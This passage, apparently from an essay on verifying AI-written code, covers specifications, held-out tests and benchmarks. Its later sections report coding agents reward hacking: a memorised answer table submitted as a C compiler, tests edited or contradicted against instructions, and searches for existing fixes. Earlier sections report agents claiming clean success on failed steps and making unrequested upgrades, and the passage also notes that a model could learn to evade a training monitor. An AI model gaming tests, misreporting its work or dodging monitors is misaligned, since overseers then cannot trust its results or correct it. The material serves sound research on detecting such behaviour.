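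The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved the whole chain in only 18.5% of its runs (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 25.7%). Thirty-eight of the 69 chains were not solved by any model. If each step had an independent 56.8% chance of passing, a model would complete an eight-step chain about 1% of the time, so successes and failures must cluster. Across all models, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% after a failed one. Early mistakes probably carry forward, but some chains are also harder than others. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to start each step from a correct solution, which they leave to future work.

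Few failures came from lack of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent that misreads the task writes tests with the same mistake, and the public tests can miss it too. Claude Fable 5.1 built a page-layout program that passed every public test but got the size of some elements wrong. Two public tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 hidden tests.

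Comparing the code with an independent reference worked better. During a migration to newer software, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In another run of the same step, it made the same upgrade but then compared the result with the original application, noticed the change and undid it.

The agents' reports were poor evidence of success. When an agent called a step complete and named no shortcoming, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Agents gave these clean reports on 73% of passed steps and 52% of failed ones, so a clean report multiplied the odds of success by only about 1.4. Clean reports from Claude Opus 5.5 were better evidence, since 26% of its steps with clean reports failed, compared with 43% of all its steps.

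*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), another study of chained requests, found that regressions were the most common first failure for every model, at 37% to 55%. Protected tests caught 1,251 regressions, and in 1,111 of these the test came from an earlier request in the same chain. The agents were mostly breaking features they had built themselves in an earlier conversation they could no longer see.

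*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that when agents built on agents' code, at most 24% of three-step chains stayed fully correct. Failures of earlier tests predicted trouble at the next step, but none of the structural measures it tried did. When the earlier tests still passed, agents' code was as good a starting point as the developers' own. This is a reason to rerun old tests before worrying about style. It is weaker evidence about readability, because agents also made the later changes, and a person who has to approve the code still needs to understand it.

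### Ranking properties by harm

Most teams can't check all nine properties thoroughly on every change, so they should start with those where a missed fault would do the most harm. The harm depends on how often the fault would occur, how much damage it would do each time, and whether anyone would notice in time to undo the damage.

Suppose the shop makes 10,000 refunds a month. A spelling mistake in the confirmation email affects all of them and costs almost nothing. If one refund in 2,000 goes out twice, at an average of $60, the shop overpays $300 a month and can ask for the money back. The missing approval check may do no harm for a year, because honest clerks ask a manager anyway. If one clerk then discovers that the check is missing and sends a friend $600 every working day, the shop loses about $12,000 a month and may recover little of it.

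An attacker chooses the input, so how often a fault appears in ordinary use is a poor guide to security. Even code that passes 300 tests on randomly chosen past refunds may still approve the one request it should refuse, and a clerk may go looking for that request.

Irreversible faults deserve an early check even when they are rare. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files or leaked secrets. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described a partial or total permanent loss. Of all the reports, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, so keeping a history of the project's code to undo changes would not be enough. These percentages don't measure how common such losses are, because people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a misplaced file.

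Damage to safeguards, logs and tests should also rank high because it makes later faults harder to notice, even though it may harm nobody directly. An inaccurate report has the same effect, since reviewers use it to decide where to look. Readability matters more the longer people will maintain the code, so it is very important in a payment system that will be maintained for ten years and hardly matters in a script that somebody will run once and delete.

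### Code that trains, tests or restrains AI

Side effects on data and behaviour on failure move up the list for code that trains an AI system, because mistakes there may not produce an error or a complaint. The duplicate-removal function that deleted every copy of a safety warning was one example. Another would be a program that skips any training file it can't read. Training would finish normally, but the model would have learned from less data than its developers think. A simple check is to count the records before and after each stage and stop if the difference is unexpected.

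The code that gives a trained model tools and manages its input also needs checks on how well the whole system works. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined a coding agent whose developers had more than 300 tests for this code. The tests checked that the software functioned, but none measured how many tasks the agent could complete, and versions that performed substantially worse reached users. The study does not claim that the missing tests were the only cause.

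For code that tests AI, the most important checks are whether its safeguards are intact and how it behaves on failure. If a grader treats the absence of reported failures as a pass, an agent whose program crashes the test run gets full marks. Zeng and colleagues designed their graders to give zero when the program won't build, when fewer tests run than expected, or when time runs out. They also attacked their own graders during development and found several that gave full credit when the work hadn't been done.

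Code that restrains AI includes sandboxes, which confine a program to part of a computer, and monitors, which block dangerous actions. Permissions and security matter most for this code, and testers have to treat the AI system itself as a possible source of hostile input. Ordinary tests are especially uninformative, because almost everything a well-behaved system asks to do is allowed. A monitor that approved every request would pass nearly all of these tests, just as the refund function did. The monitor's developers also have to decide what happens when it crashes. If the AI system is allowed to keep running without it, anything that crashes the monitor also removes the restraint. Blocking every action until the monitor restarts is safer but interrupts legitimate work, and people have a reason to switch off a monitor that crashes every day.

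## Writing the intention down and checking what was written

The shop's rule that refunds above $500 need a manager's approval is written in English, so a computer can't check code against it mechanically. A language model can read both the rule and the code and give an opinion, but that opinion may be wrong too. Lahiri uses the term intent formalization for translating a user's informal wishes into specifications that a machine can check. GitHub's Spec Kit organises AI coding around requirements written in ordinary language, which makes it easier to trace why a piece of code exists, but those requirements are still too informal to check mechanically.

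### Four levels of specification

Lahiri distinguishes four levels of specification. The simplest is a test, which gives one input and the expected result. For example, a test might specify that a request for $600 without approval should be refused. A test takes minutes to write, works in any programming language, and makes sense to a shop manager who can't program. But it covers only the input it names, so code that refused the $600 request but paid out $700 without approval would pass.

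A code contract is a condition that the program checks as it runs. For the refund rule, one line before the payment is enough:

```
assert amount <= 500 or is_manager(approved_by)
```

This line stops the program with an error if the amount is above $500 and the approver isn't a manager. It applies to every refund but, like any runtime check, reveals a fault only when a real request triggers the error.

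A logical contract is a condition written in a language designed for proofs, such as Dafny, F* or Verus. Before the code runs, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every possible input. Programmers can also write conditions that no running program could check, such as one about every whole number. Logical contracts take much more skill, because the conditions are harder to write and programmers often have to help the verifier finish a proof. AI has begun to reduce this work. Lahiri cites VeriStruct, a system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules of linked lists, hash maps and similar structures.

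The fourth level is a domain-specific language, a small language for one kind of task. A specification in such a language is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. In the 3DGen system, AI agents read the documents that define internet protocols and describe each message format in a language called 3D. A compiler then turns the description into a parser, the code that reads incoming messages, with a proof that the parser is correct. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. Somebody first had to build the language and its compiler, which is worth doing only where people need many similar programs.

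Lahiri thinks teams can start using tests and code contracts now, in the languages they already use. Tests can also expose a bad contract, and a good contract can guide a proof.

Specifying the code at a higher level doesn't settle what the shop means by its rule. If the shop wants two $300 refunds on one order to need approval, proving that the code meets the contract above would only prove that it follows the wrong rule.

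### Asking about inputs on which programs differ

TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two American universities, finds ambiguities like this by comparing programs. Lahiri illustrates it with the request "Find the shared elements from two lists." It works in five steps:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. Some of the candidates might return each shared number once, while others keep repeats.
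2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. Given [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], they all return [2,3], so that test can't separate them. Given [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], some return [2] and others [2,2].
3. TiCoder picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and asks the user whether its expected result, here [2,2], is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the program needn't handle this input. If the answer is no, TiCoder discards every candidate that returns [2,2].
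5. TiCoder repeats the last two steps until it runs out of useful tests or reaches a set number of questions. It then shows the remaining candidates, along with the tests that the user approved, which the developer can keep and rerun after later changes.

TiCoder measures how evenly a test splits the candidates by dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. With ten candidates, a split of five and five scores 1, and either answer removes half of them. A split of nine and one scores 1/9, and one of the two answers removes only one program. At best, every answer halves the list, so five questions can single out one program among 32.

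On easy problems, users need to answer few questions. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) evaluated TiCoder on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. The first test TiCoder proposed matched the intent in 61% of MBPP tasks and 73% of HumanEval tasks, and on average it found a matching test within two questions.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder on 15 people. Each person did three short tasks, picking the correct program from a set of five that included four buggy ones written by GPT-3.5. Without TiCoder, participants judged the code correctly 40% of the time. When they first answered yes-or-no questions about two tests, this rose to 84%, a statistically significant difference, and they reported less mental effort. When they instead had to supply the expected result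 themselves, they judged the code correctly 64% of the time, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

The study had only 15 participants, and each did one task under each condition, so the rise from 40% to 84% is a rise from 6 people to about 13. Lahiri, who co-wrote the study, calls the participants professional developers in his 2026 article, but the study's table lists nine of the 15 as working in academia. The researchers also chose tests they knew would eliminate one or two of the wrong programs. In real use, a model might not propose any test that useful.

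Users can also answer wrongly, and TiCoder then discards every correct program. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. They consider it essential to let users skip a question.

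They also ran a larger trial without people, on MBPP and HumanEval with four language models. After five questions, the share of tasks where the model's top program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average. But the answers came from a reference solution instead of a user, and they were always correct.

Even if the user answers every question correctly, TiCoder can miss a misunderstanding that all the candidates share, because it finds ambiguities only where candidates differ. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, give an example from Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. They asked six language models to copy a file from one path to another, meaning both paths to be on the remote machine. All six models wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer to the remote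 one. Comparing those programs would not lead TiCoder to ask which machine the user meant. Generating more varied candidates might help, but Lahiri notes that this becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

### Bugs caught by AI-written postconditions

Language models can also write postconditions from the comments programmers leave beside their code. *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) tested this on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. The postconditions caught 64 of the bugs, about one in eight by Lahiri's count. One was in the mathematics library Apache Commons Math, where a method that reverses the direction of a line lost numerical precision. GPT-4 wrote several postconditions that detected it.

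The postconditions also caught bugs that an older tool, Daikon, had missed. Daikon infers rules from how a program behaves when it runs, so if the program always makes the same mistake, Daikon may infer the mistake as a rule. A model that works from the comments can detect when the code doesn't match its description.

The researchers counted a bug as caught if a postcondition could tell the buggy code from the corrected code. They had both versions, but a developer has only the current code. When a postcondition fails, the developer has to work out whether the code or the postcondition is wrong, and postconditions are often wrong. Even in the best configuration, all ten attempts at a postcondition disagreed with the correct code on the project's tests for about a quarter of the functions. The models used date from 2023, and newer ones probably do better, but a developer would still need some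 way to judge a postcondition before relying on it.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification is unsound if it is so strict that it rejects a correct program, and incomplete if it is so loose that it accepts an incorrect one. Nobody can compute soundness or completeness directly, because which programs are correct depends on what the user wants. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) therefore measures both against tests that each pair an input with a correct output. A specification is sound with respect to the tests if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a tool changes the correct outputs into wrong ones and calculates the fraction that the specification rejects. Both measurements can be made before the program is written.

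GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny for the shared-elements task, and the researchers who compiled the dataset rated it "strong", their highest grade. In Python, with `a` and `b` as the two lists, its two conditions would be:

```
all(x in a and x in b for x in result)
len(result) == len(set(result))
```

The first condition requires every number in the result to occur in both lists, and the second forbids repeats. One of the dataset's tests gives the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] and expects [4,5]. The specification accepts [4,5], so it is sound on this test. The table below lists five wrong results for checking whether the specification is also complete.

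| Result | Original specification | Repaired specification |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] (expected) | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | accepts | rejects |
| [6] | rejects | rejects |
| [4,5,9] | rejects | rejects |
| [4,5,5] | rejects | rejects |

The original specification rejects three of the five wrong results, so its completeness is 0.6, the same score that Lahiri's tool gave it. The specification doesn't require the result to contain all the shared numbers. An empty list contains no wrong numbers and no repeats, so it satisfies both conditions whatever the inputs. A verifier would accept a program that always returned an empty list, and the proof would be valid.

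Lahiri's repair changes one symbol in the Dafny version, turning "if a number is in the result, it is in both lists" into "if and only if". In Python, this amounts to adding a third condition:

```
all(x in result for x in a if x in b)
```

The repaired specification rejects all five wrong results and the empty list. It accepts [5,4], which is fine if the user doesn't care about order.

The completeness score depends on which wrong outputs the tool tries. If the empty list were added as a sixth wrong result, the original specification would score 3/6, or 0.5. Somebody also has to decide which results are wrong. The benchmark's original Python test compared results as sets, which ignore repeats, so it would have accepted [4,5,5], which GPT-4's specification rejects. The request mentions only "shared elements", so a user might want either behavior, and no score can determine which one.

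A specification can also be sound with respect to the tests and still be wrong. One that required the result to be [4,5] for every pair of lists would score perfectly for both soundness and completeness on the single test above. A second test with a different answer would expose this error, but a subtler one could go undetected through many tests.

Even so, Lahiri's tool exposed three specifications that careful reviewers had rated strong but that were too loose. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept an answer of a million for a list of small numbers. At the time of writing, the tool could analyse 64 of the dataset's 153 specifications, and its scores mostly agreed with the human ratings.

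The tool also rejected some strong specifications because the dataset's tests were wrong. For example, the cube of 5 had been miscopied as 25 instead of 125. A failed check doesn't show whether the mistake is in the specification or the test, so a person still has to look.

### Putting the specification into plain language

Most users can't read Dafny, so they can't judge whether a specification written in it matches what they meant. An open-source tool called claimcheck, released in February 2026, translates the specification back into English. *New open tool*, by team member fernanda, presents claimcheck as a way to narrow the intent gap.

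Claimcheck works on lemmas, statements that Dafny has proved about a program. According to the developers' documentation on Socket's *claimcheck* page, one language model is given only the lemma and describes it in English. It isn't given the original requirement because it might read the requirement into the lemma. A second model compares the description with the requirement and confirms or disputes the match.

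The developers tested the tool on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas, eight of which they had deliberately made faulty. Over three runs, the two-model version judged 96.3% of the pairs correctly. A version in which one model did both steps was right on 86.1%, and a version that gave Claude Code everything at once was right on 69.4%. The Claude Code version scored lower than a tool that simply confirmed every pair, which would have been right on 28 of the 36, or 77.8%.

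These results fit the idea that hiding the requirement helps, but the versions also differed in their models, their instructions and how many pairs they handled at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding it. The developers also tested their own tool on a small set, and the faults they planted may be easier to find than accidental ones.

Omissions are particularly hard to notice in a translation. The documentation for a related tool, on Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page, shows how to write an English description beside a formal specification. Its example function "clamps" a number `x` into a range, which normally means leaving `x` alone if it is inside the range and moving it to the nearest end if it isn't. The formal conditions require only that the result lie within the range, without referring to `x`, so a function that always returned the bottom of the range would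 satisfy them. An accurate translation would be "the result is between the lowest and highest allowed values", and a hurried reader might well accept that as a description of clamping.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another step. After translating the formal statement into English, a model translates the English into a second formal statement, and software checks whether the two formal statements are logically equivalent. If they aren't, at least one of the translations has changed the meaning. Even if they are equivalent, the first statement may still be wrong. For example, GPT-4's shared-elements specification could be translated into English and back unchanged, and it would still allow an empty list. The method therefore requires equivalence but also compares the English texts separately.

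There is little evidence that translating back beats other checks. *claimcheck* (2026), a paper on the same approach, notes that most earlier systems reported only their overall performance, not the effect of back-translation. In one direct comparison on hand-labelled mathematical statements, back-translation scored 0.65 and the alternative 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that a round trip isn't always a reliable sign of a good translation. Its method instead checks clause by clause that everything in the request appears in the formal version, and vice versa. This would be better at catching missing requirements, if the request states them.

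Councilman and colleagues make the formal language readable, so that it doesn't need to be translated back. In their system, Astrogator, a formal query for an Ansible task looks like "create user with name=ansible in supplemental groups=wheel". The user confirms that the query matches the intention, and a verifier then checks AI-written code against the query. Like Lahiri, the researchers argue that only the user can confirm the match.

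The queries leave out technical details to keep users from approving something they don't understand. A user can ask for "numpy", a Python library, without knowing that its package has a different name on some systems. Astrogator looks up the right name in a knowledge base, so the user has to trust the knowledge base for such details.

A query can leave some choices open. For example, it may specify a copy of a project stored with Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, without specifying whether the program should install Git or rely on an existing installation. Astrogator can identify such choices, and Councilman and colleagues propose showing them to the user. In their evaluation, however, the verifier accepted any program that satisfied the query. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of correct programs and caught 92% of incorrect ones. These figures don't measure whether users can spot a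 wrong query. The researchers haven't built the step that turns a user's request into a query, and they warn that an AI-written query could lead to a guarantee about the wrong thing.

VeriSpecGen links each part of a formal specification to a requirement in plain language. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, illustrate it with a request to find the most frequent element in a list. A language model splits the request into three requirements: the list isn't empty, no other element occurs more often than the result, and a rule decides ties. For each requirement, it writes examples that the specification should accept and examples that it should reject. For the list [1,2], where both numbers occur once, an early specification accepted 2 although the tie-breaking rule excluded it. Because the failed example was linked to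 the tie-breaking requirement, the system could repair only the clause for that requirement. Once all the examples pass, the model looks for new ones that might break the specification.

On the VERINA benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote acceptable specifications for 59.0% of tasks when working directly, 72.2% when it reviewed and revised its own work, and 86.6% with VeriSpecGen. A smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, fell from 29.3% to 27.0% when it reviewed its own work but reached 50.3% with VeriSpecGen. Concrete examples linked to requirements therefore seem to help more than asking a model whether its specification looks right.

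VeriSpecGen, however, has no step in which the user answers questions. A language model extracts the requirements, and in the VERINA experiments an AI-written program supplied the expected outputs. If the request doesn't mention ties, the model has to guess a rule, and the finished specification will enforce that guess. The plain-language list of requirements would be a good thing to show the user, since a manager who can't read formal logic can still say whether the tie-breaking rule is right.

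### When people discover what they want

All of these methods assume that the user has an intention to compare the specification with, but that intention may be incomplete until the user sees a result, as with the scrambled list of numbers earlier. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants wrote criteria for grading the output of language models, but they needed to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. They added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and reinterpreted their existing criteria as they graded more. The study calls this criteria drift. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) makes a similar point against evaluation tools that require people to state all their criteria at the start.

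Both studies are about grading AI output, but the same thing plausibly happens when people specify programs. If so, a specification that the user approves before seeing any results will probably have gaps, and a proof that the code meets the specification won't reveal those gaps.

One answer is to revise the specification in rounds. TiCoder does this on a small scale by showing users a possible result before they choose a program. The instructions for claimcheck describe a longer cycle. When the tool marks a claim as disputed, the AI suggests a change to either the formal code or the wording of the requirement. If the user agrees, the AI makes the change and repeats the checks. Mirchev, Costea and Singh (2024) likewise revise a program, its specification and its tests until all three agree, then translate the result into plain language for the developer to inspect. They report that this increased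 the share of AI-written Dafny programs that could be verified.

Revising a specification is risky because people may change it to suit the program. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, participants sometimes reinterpreted a criterion to fit what the model was doing, and one gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) examined how much of the drift is a real change of mind and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people happened to see. It found that some concerns became less common once participants began reviewing outputs, perhaps because the examples narrowed their attention. Similarly, if the shop's code allows two $300 refunds on one order, a developer might decide that the shop never meant the limit to apply to the total, because loosening the specification is easier than fixing the code.

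The safest way to settle such a case is to ask the rule's owner about a concrete example, without revealing what the program does: "A clerk refunds $300 on an order, then another $300. Should the second refund need a manager?" The answer is better evidence of the intention than approval of something the program already does. But people make more mistakes when they have to work out an answer themselves. In the TiCoder study, half the participants got the missing number wrong. The questioner should therefore follow up a surprising answer with another question. It also helps to keep the examples the user has already approved. If a revised specification changes the answer to one of them, the user should have to agree to that change explicitly.

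Rounds of revision work best when a wrong result appears early and does little damage. A user who sees [2,2] can correct the program within a minute. But the shop might not discover that its limit doesn't cover repeated refunds until a clerk has exploited the gap for months. For rules like this, somebody has to imagine the bad result and ask the shop about it before the code goes live.

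## Designing tests that the code was not fitted to

When an agent edits its code until the tests pass, the pass becomes weaker evidence with every version it tries. Suppose the shop turns its refund rules into tests, and a wrong program has a 2% chance of passing them all. If the agent writes a single program and it passes, the shop has good reason to trust it. But if the agent can't write a correct program and tries 100 unrelated wrong ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and the agent will hand in that one. Real attempts are related, because each failed test gives the agent a hint about what to change, and this usually makes a pass even more likely.

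A held-out test avoids this problem because the author of the code never sees it. If the shop runs a held-out suite once, on the version the agent hands in, a wrong program still has only a 2% chance of passing, however many versions came before it. This assumes that the two suites don't miss the same mistakes.

AI companies also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour passed the tests. Some of that behaviour is reward hacking. Researchers have seen agents edit the tests, write special cases for the tested inputs, interfere with how the tests compare results, and look up existing solutions.

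### Single features and combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping records separately, while a held-out test needs both in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

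The benchmark measures the gap between the pass rate on the visible tests and the lower pass rate on the held-out tests. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000 lines.

Zhao and his co-workers report that the gap grows by 27 or 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. This is growth in the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, not in the typical gap. The trend has an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The trend is a reason to be wary of large programs in general, but it is a poor predictor of the gap in any particular program.

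In the most extreme case, an agent that had to write a C compiler handed in a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

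### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the reward hacking gap, but most of the gap doesn't seem to come from deliberate gaming. They inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its grouping code couldn't use columns from a joined table. The researchers don't consider this deliberate.

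Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests that they can write the separate features but can't design a program in which those features share information. If the gap mainly measured clever exploitation, stronger models should have the larger gaps.

Combining features is also harder than writing them one at a time, so some gap would probably appear even if the agent had never seen the visible tests. The researchers have one such case, a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. This comparison is imperfect because the compiler's developers had tested it on a public collection of C programs, which is also the source of 150 of the 299 held-out tests.

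Showing agents the combination tests helps to separate the two explanations. If an agent could have built the combinations but had no reason to, its gap should shrink, as it did on one database task, from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved, which suggests that those agents couldn't build the combinations.

A small drop on held-out tests is normal. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, and runs that an AI judge labelled as reward hacking had much larger drops. The judge had seen the held-out scores, so the two measures aren't independent. For the shop, a large gap means the program is worse than its visible score, whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. An agent that games its tests needs tighter controls,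 while one that can't do the work needs a smaller task or a better model.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming separately from inability by using tasks that no correct program can pass. It takes existing coding tasks and changes their tests to contradict the specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, but include a test that requires it to reject 7. The instructions tell agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that passes has therefore violated the specification or the instructions.

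GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench when one test expected a wrong result, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems in which one test expected a wrong result. More capable models generally violated their instructions more often, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

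A violation isn't always deceptive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once corrected a faulty test and reported the change, which many developers would welcome if they hadn't forbidden it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids obviously impossible tasks because an agent may conclude that the assignment is broken and try to repair it.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and recorded what each agent told the user. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. Each model made 120 attempts, under varying pressure and sometimes with a warning that a human auditor would review its changes. They counted a violation if the agent edited the tests or changed its program to pass the incorrect test.

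| Model | Violations in 120 attempts | Violations where the agent clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | none to explain |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | none to explain |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two Claude models told the user about the wrong test in 238 of their 240 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen a shortcut when asked about 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but those answers didn't predict its behaviour.

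The violation counts should be interpreted carefully because the instructions were contradictory. They asked for code that follows the specification, but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added guidance that the specification takes priority and that the agent should report a contradictory test and leave it failing, there were no violations in 280 further attempts. The original rates therefore partly measure how each model resolves an unclear instruction. The last column is more worrying, because an agent that must choose between two demands can still tell the user which one it dropped.

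Clear instructions may help less on larger projects. In ImpossibleBench, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on one set of short problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the tasks from SWE-bench. Nobody appears to have tested Ozer and Nti's added guidance on a large project.

Agents also differ in which shortcuts they take. Phan and colleagues asked nine current agents to fix software whose stored history contained the existing fix, and measured the share of tasks in which each agent went looking for it. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol to 68%. But GPT-6 Sol averaged 72% across all ten of the benchmark's categories, most of which don't involve repairing software. So avoiding one kind of shortcut is little evidence that an agent will avoid others.

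### When hidden tests add little

Held-out tests exposed failures in SpecBench that the visible tests missed, but *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that they added little. The study gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, left the test files open to editing, and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, three relied on rough rules that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other programs relied on rough rules that happened to pass every test, including the held-out ones.

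Gabor and colleagues drew their benchmark's held-out tests at random from the same collection as the visible tests, so both sets had the same gaps. Such tests can catch a program that has memorized answers, but not one that exploits a pattern in the whole collection. SpecBench's held-out tests instead check something that the visible ones leave out. Held-out tests should therefore differ in kind from the visible tests, as well as being kept secret.

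An AI judge that read the finished code did better in *EvilGenie*. On problems with clear requirements, the GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But there were only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking in total, and the researchers didn't read every program that the automated checks cleared. Contest programs are also short, and in *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. *ProgramBench* (2026) used nine AI judges to look for cheating by agents rebuilding whole programs, and the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the stronger models' tasks.

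### Training against an imperfect check

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes the difficulty of designing a check for use in training. The check should be scalable, meaning practical to run on a huge number of attempts. It should also be faithful, meaning it captures what users want and not a narrow substitute, and robust, meaning it still works as the model gets better at satisfying it.

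The team argues that most existing checks achieve only two of these aims. Tests are fast and fairly robust but cover a small part of what users want. AI judges are also fast and can assess more of it, but a model can learn to exploit them. For example, when judges scored web pages from code and screenshots, the model learned to write ever longer code because this raised its score. Human experts are faithful and robust but too slow. The compiler that memorized its tests suggests that tests are less robust than the team's classification implies, at least when the agent can see them.

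The team then tried two remedies for tasks like those in SWE-bench. An AI judge filtered out training tasks whose instructions were unclear or didn't match their tests, and a monitor examined each attempt's commands, network use and edits. Training penalised any suspicious shortcut the monitor found, such as a search for the original fix. The team reports that with both remedies, the share of attempts that passed by a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

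The two kinds of pass add up to a total pass rate of 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it, so anyone who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that took more shortcuts.

The fall to 0.56% is not conclusive on its own. In the paper's introduction, the team credits both the filter and the monitor, but its detailed comparison is between training with and without the monitor, so it doesn't measure the filter's contribution. The team also uses the monitor to determine which passes count as hacked. Penalising a model for triggering the monitor could teach it to avoid shortcuts or to use ones that the monitor doesn't detect, and either would lower the figure. The team reduces the risk of undetected shortcuts by having an AI reviewer look for new ones after each stage of training and adding them to the monitor. A human audit of the passes labelled clean would provide stronger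 evidence.

### Four techniques

Four techniques make it harder for code to pass without being correct. They work equally well on code written by people.

**Held-out combination tests.** The tester writes hidden tests that combine features the agent's visible tests check separately. For example, one visible test might confirm that a shop's refund function refuses any refund larger than the customer's payment, and another that a partial refund works. A hidden test might then request two $50 refunds on an $80 order. Each refund is smaller than the payment, so the function allows both and the shop pays back $100, unless other code reduces the recorded payment after the first refund.

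Ten features have 45 possible pairs and 120 groups of three, so the tester has to choose which to test, preferably starting with combinations that could cost the shop money. Every held-out test must follow from the specification, or it may reject correct code, as some of SWE-bench's tests did.

**Property-based testing.** The tester writes a rule that every result must satisfy, and a program checks it on many random inputs. Like any specification, the rule has to be complete enough to exclude useless answers. Gabor and colleagues retell how GenProg, an early system that evolved programs by trial and error, passed a check that a list was in order by returning an empty one. The following test therefore has a second rule, that the result must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

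```
for _ in range(1000):
    numbers = random.choices(range(10), k=5)
    result = sort_list(list(numbers))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)
```

Because the inputs change with every run, an agent can't store the answers to fixed tests. But the tester has to choose the range of inputs carefully. Suppose `sort_list` has a bug that drops repeated numbers. If each list has five numbers from 0 to 9, about 70% of the random lists contain a repeat, so the test finds the bug almost immediately. If the numbers come from a range of a million, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat, and all 1,000 tests would probably pass. The test above also never tries a negative number or an empty list.

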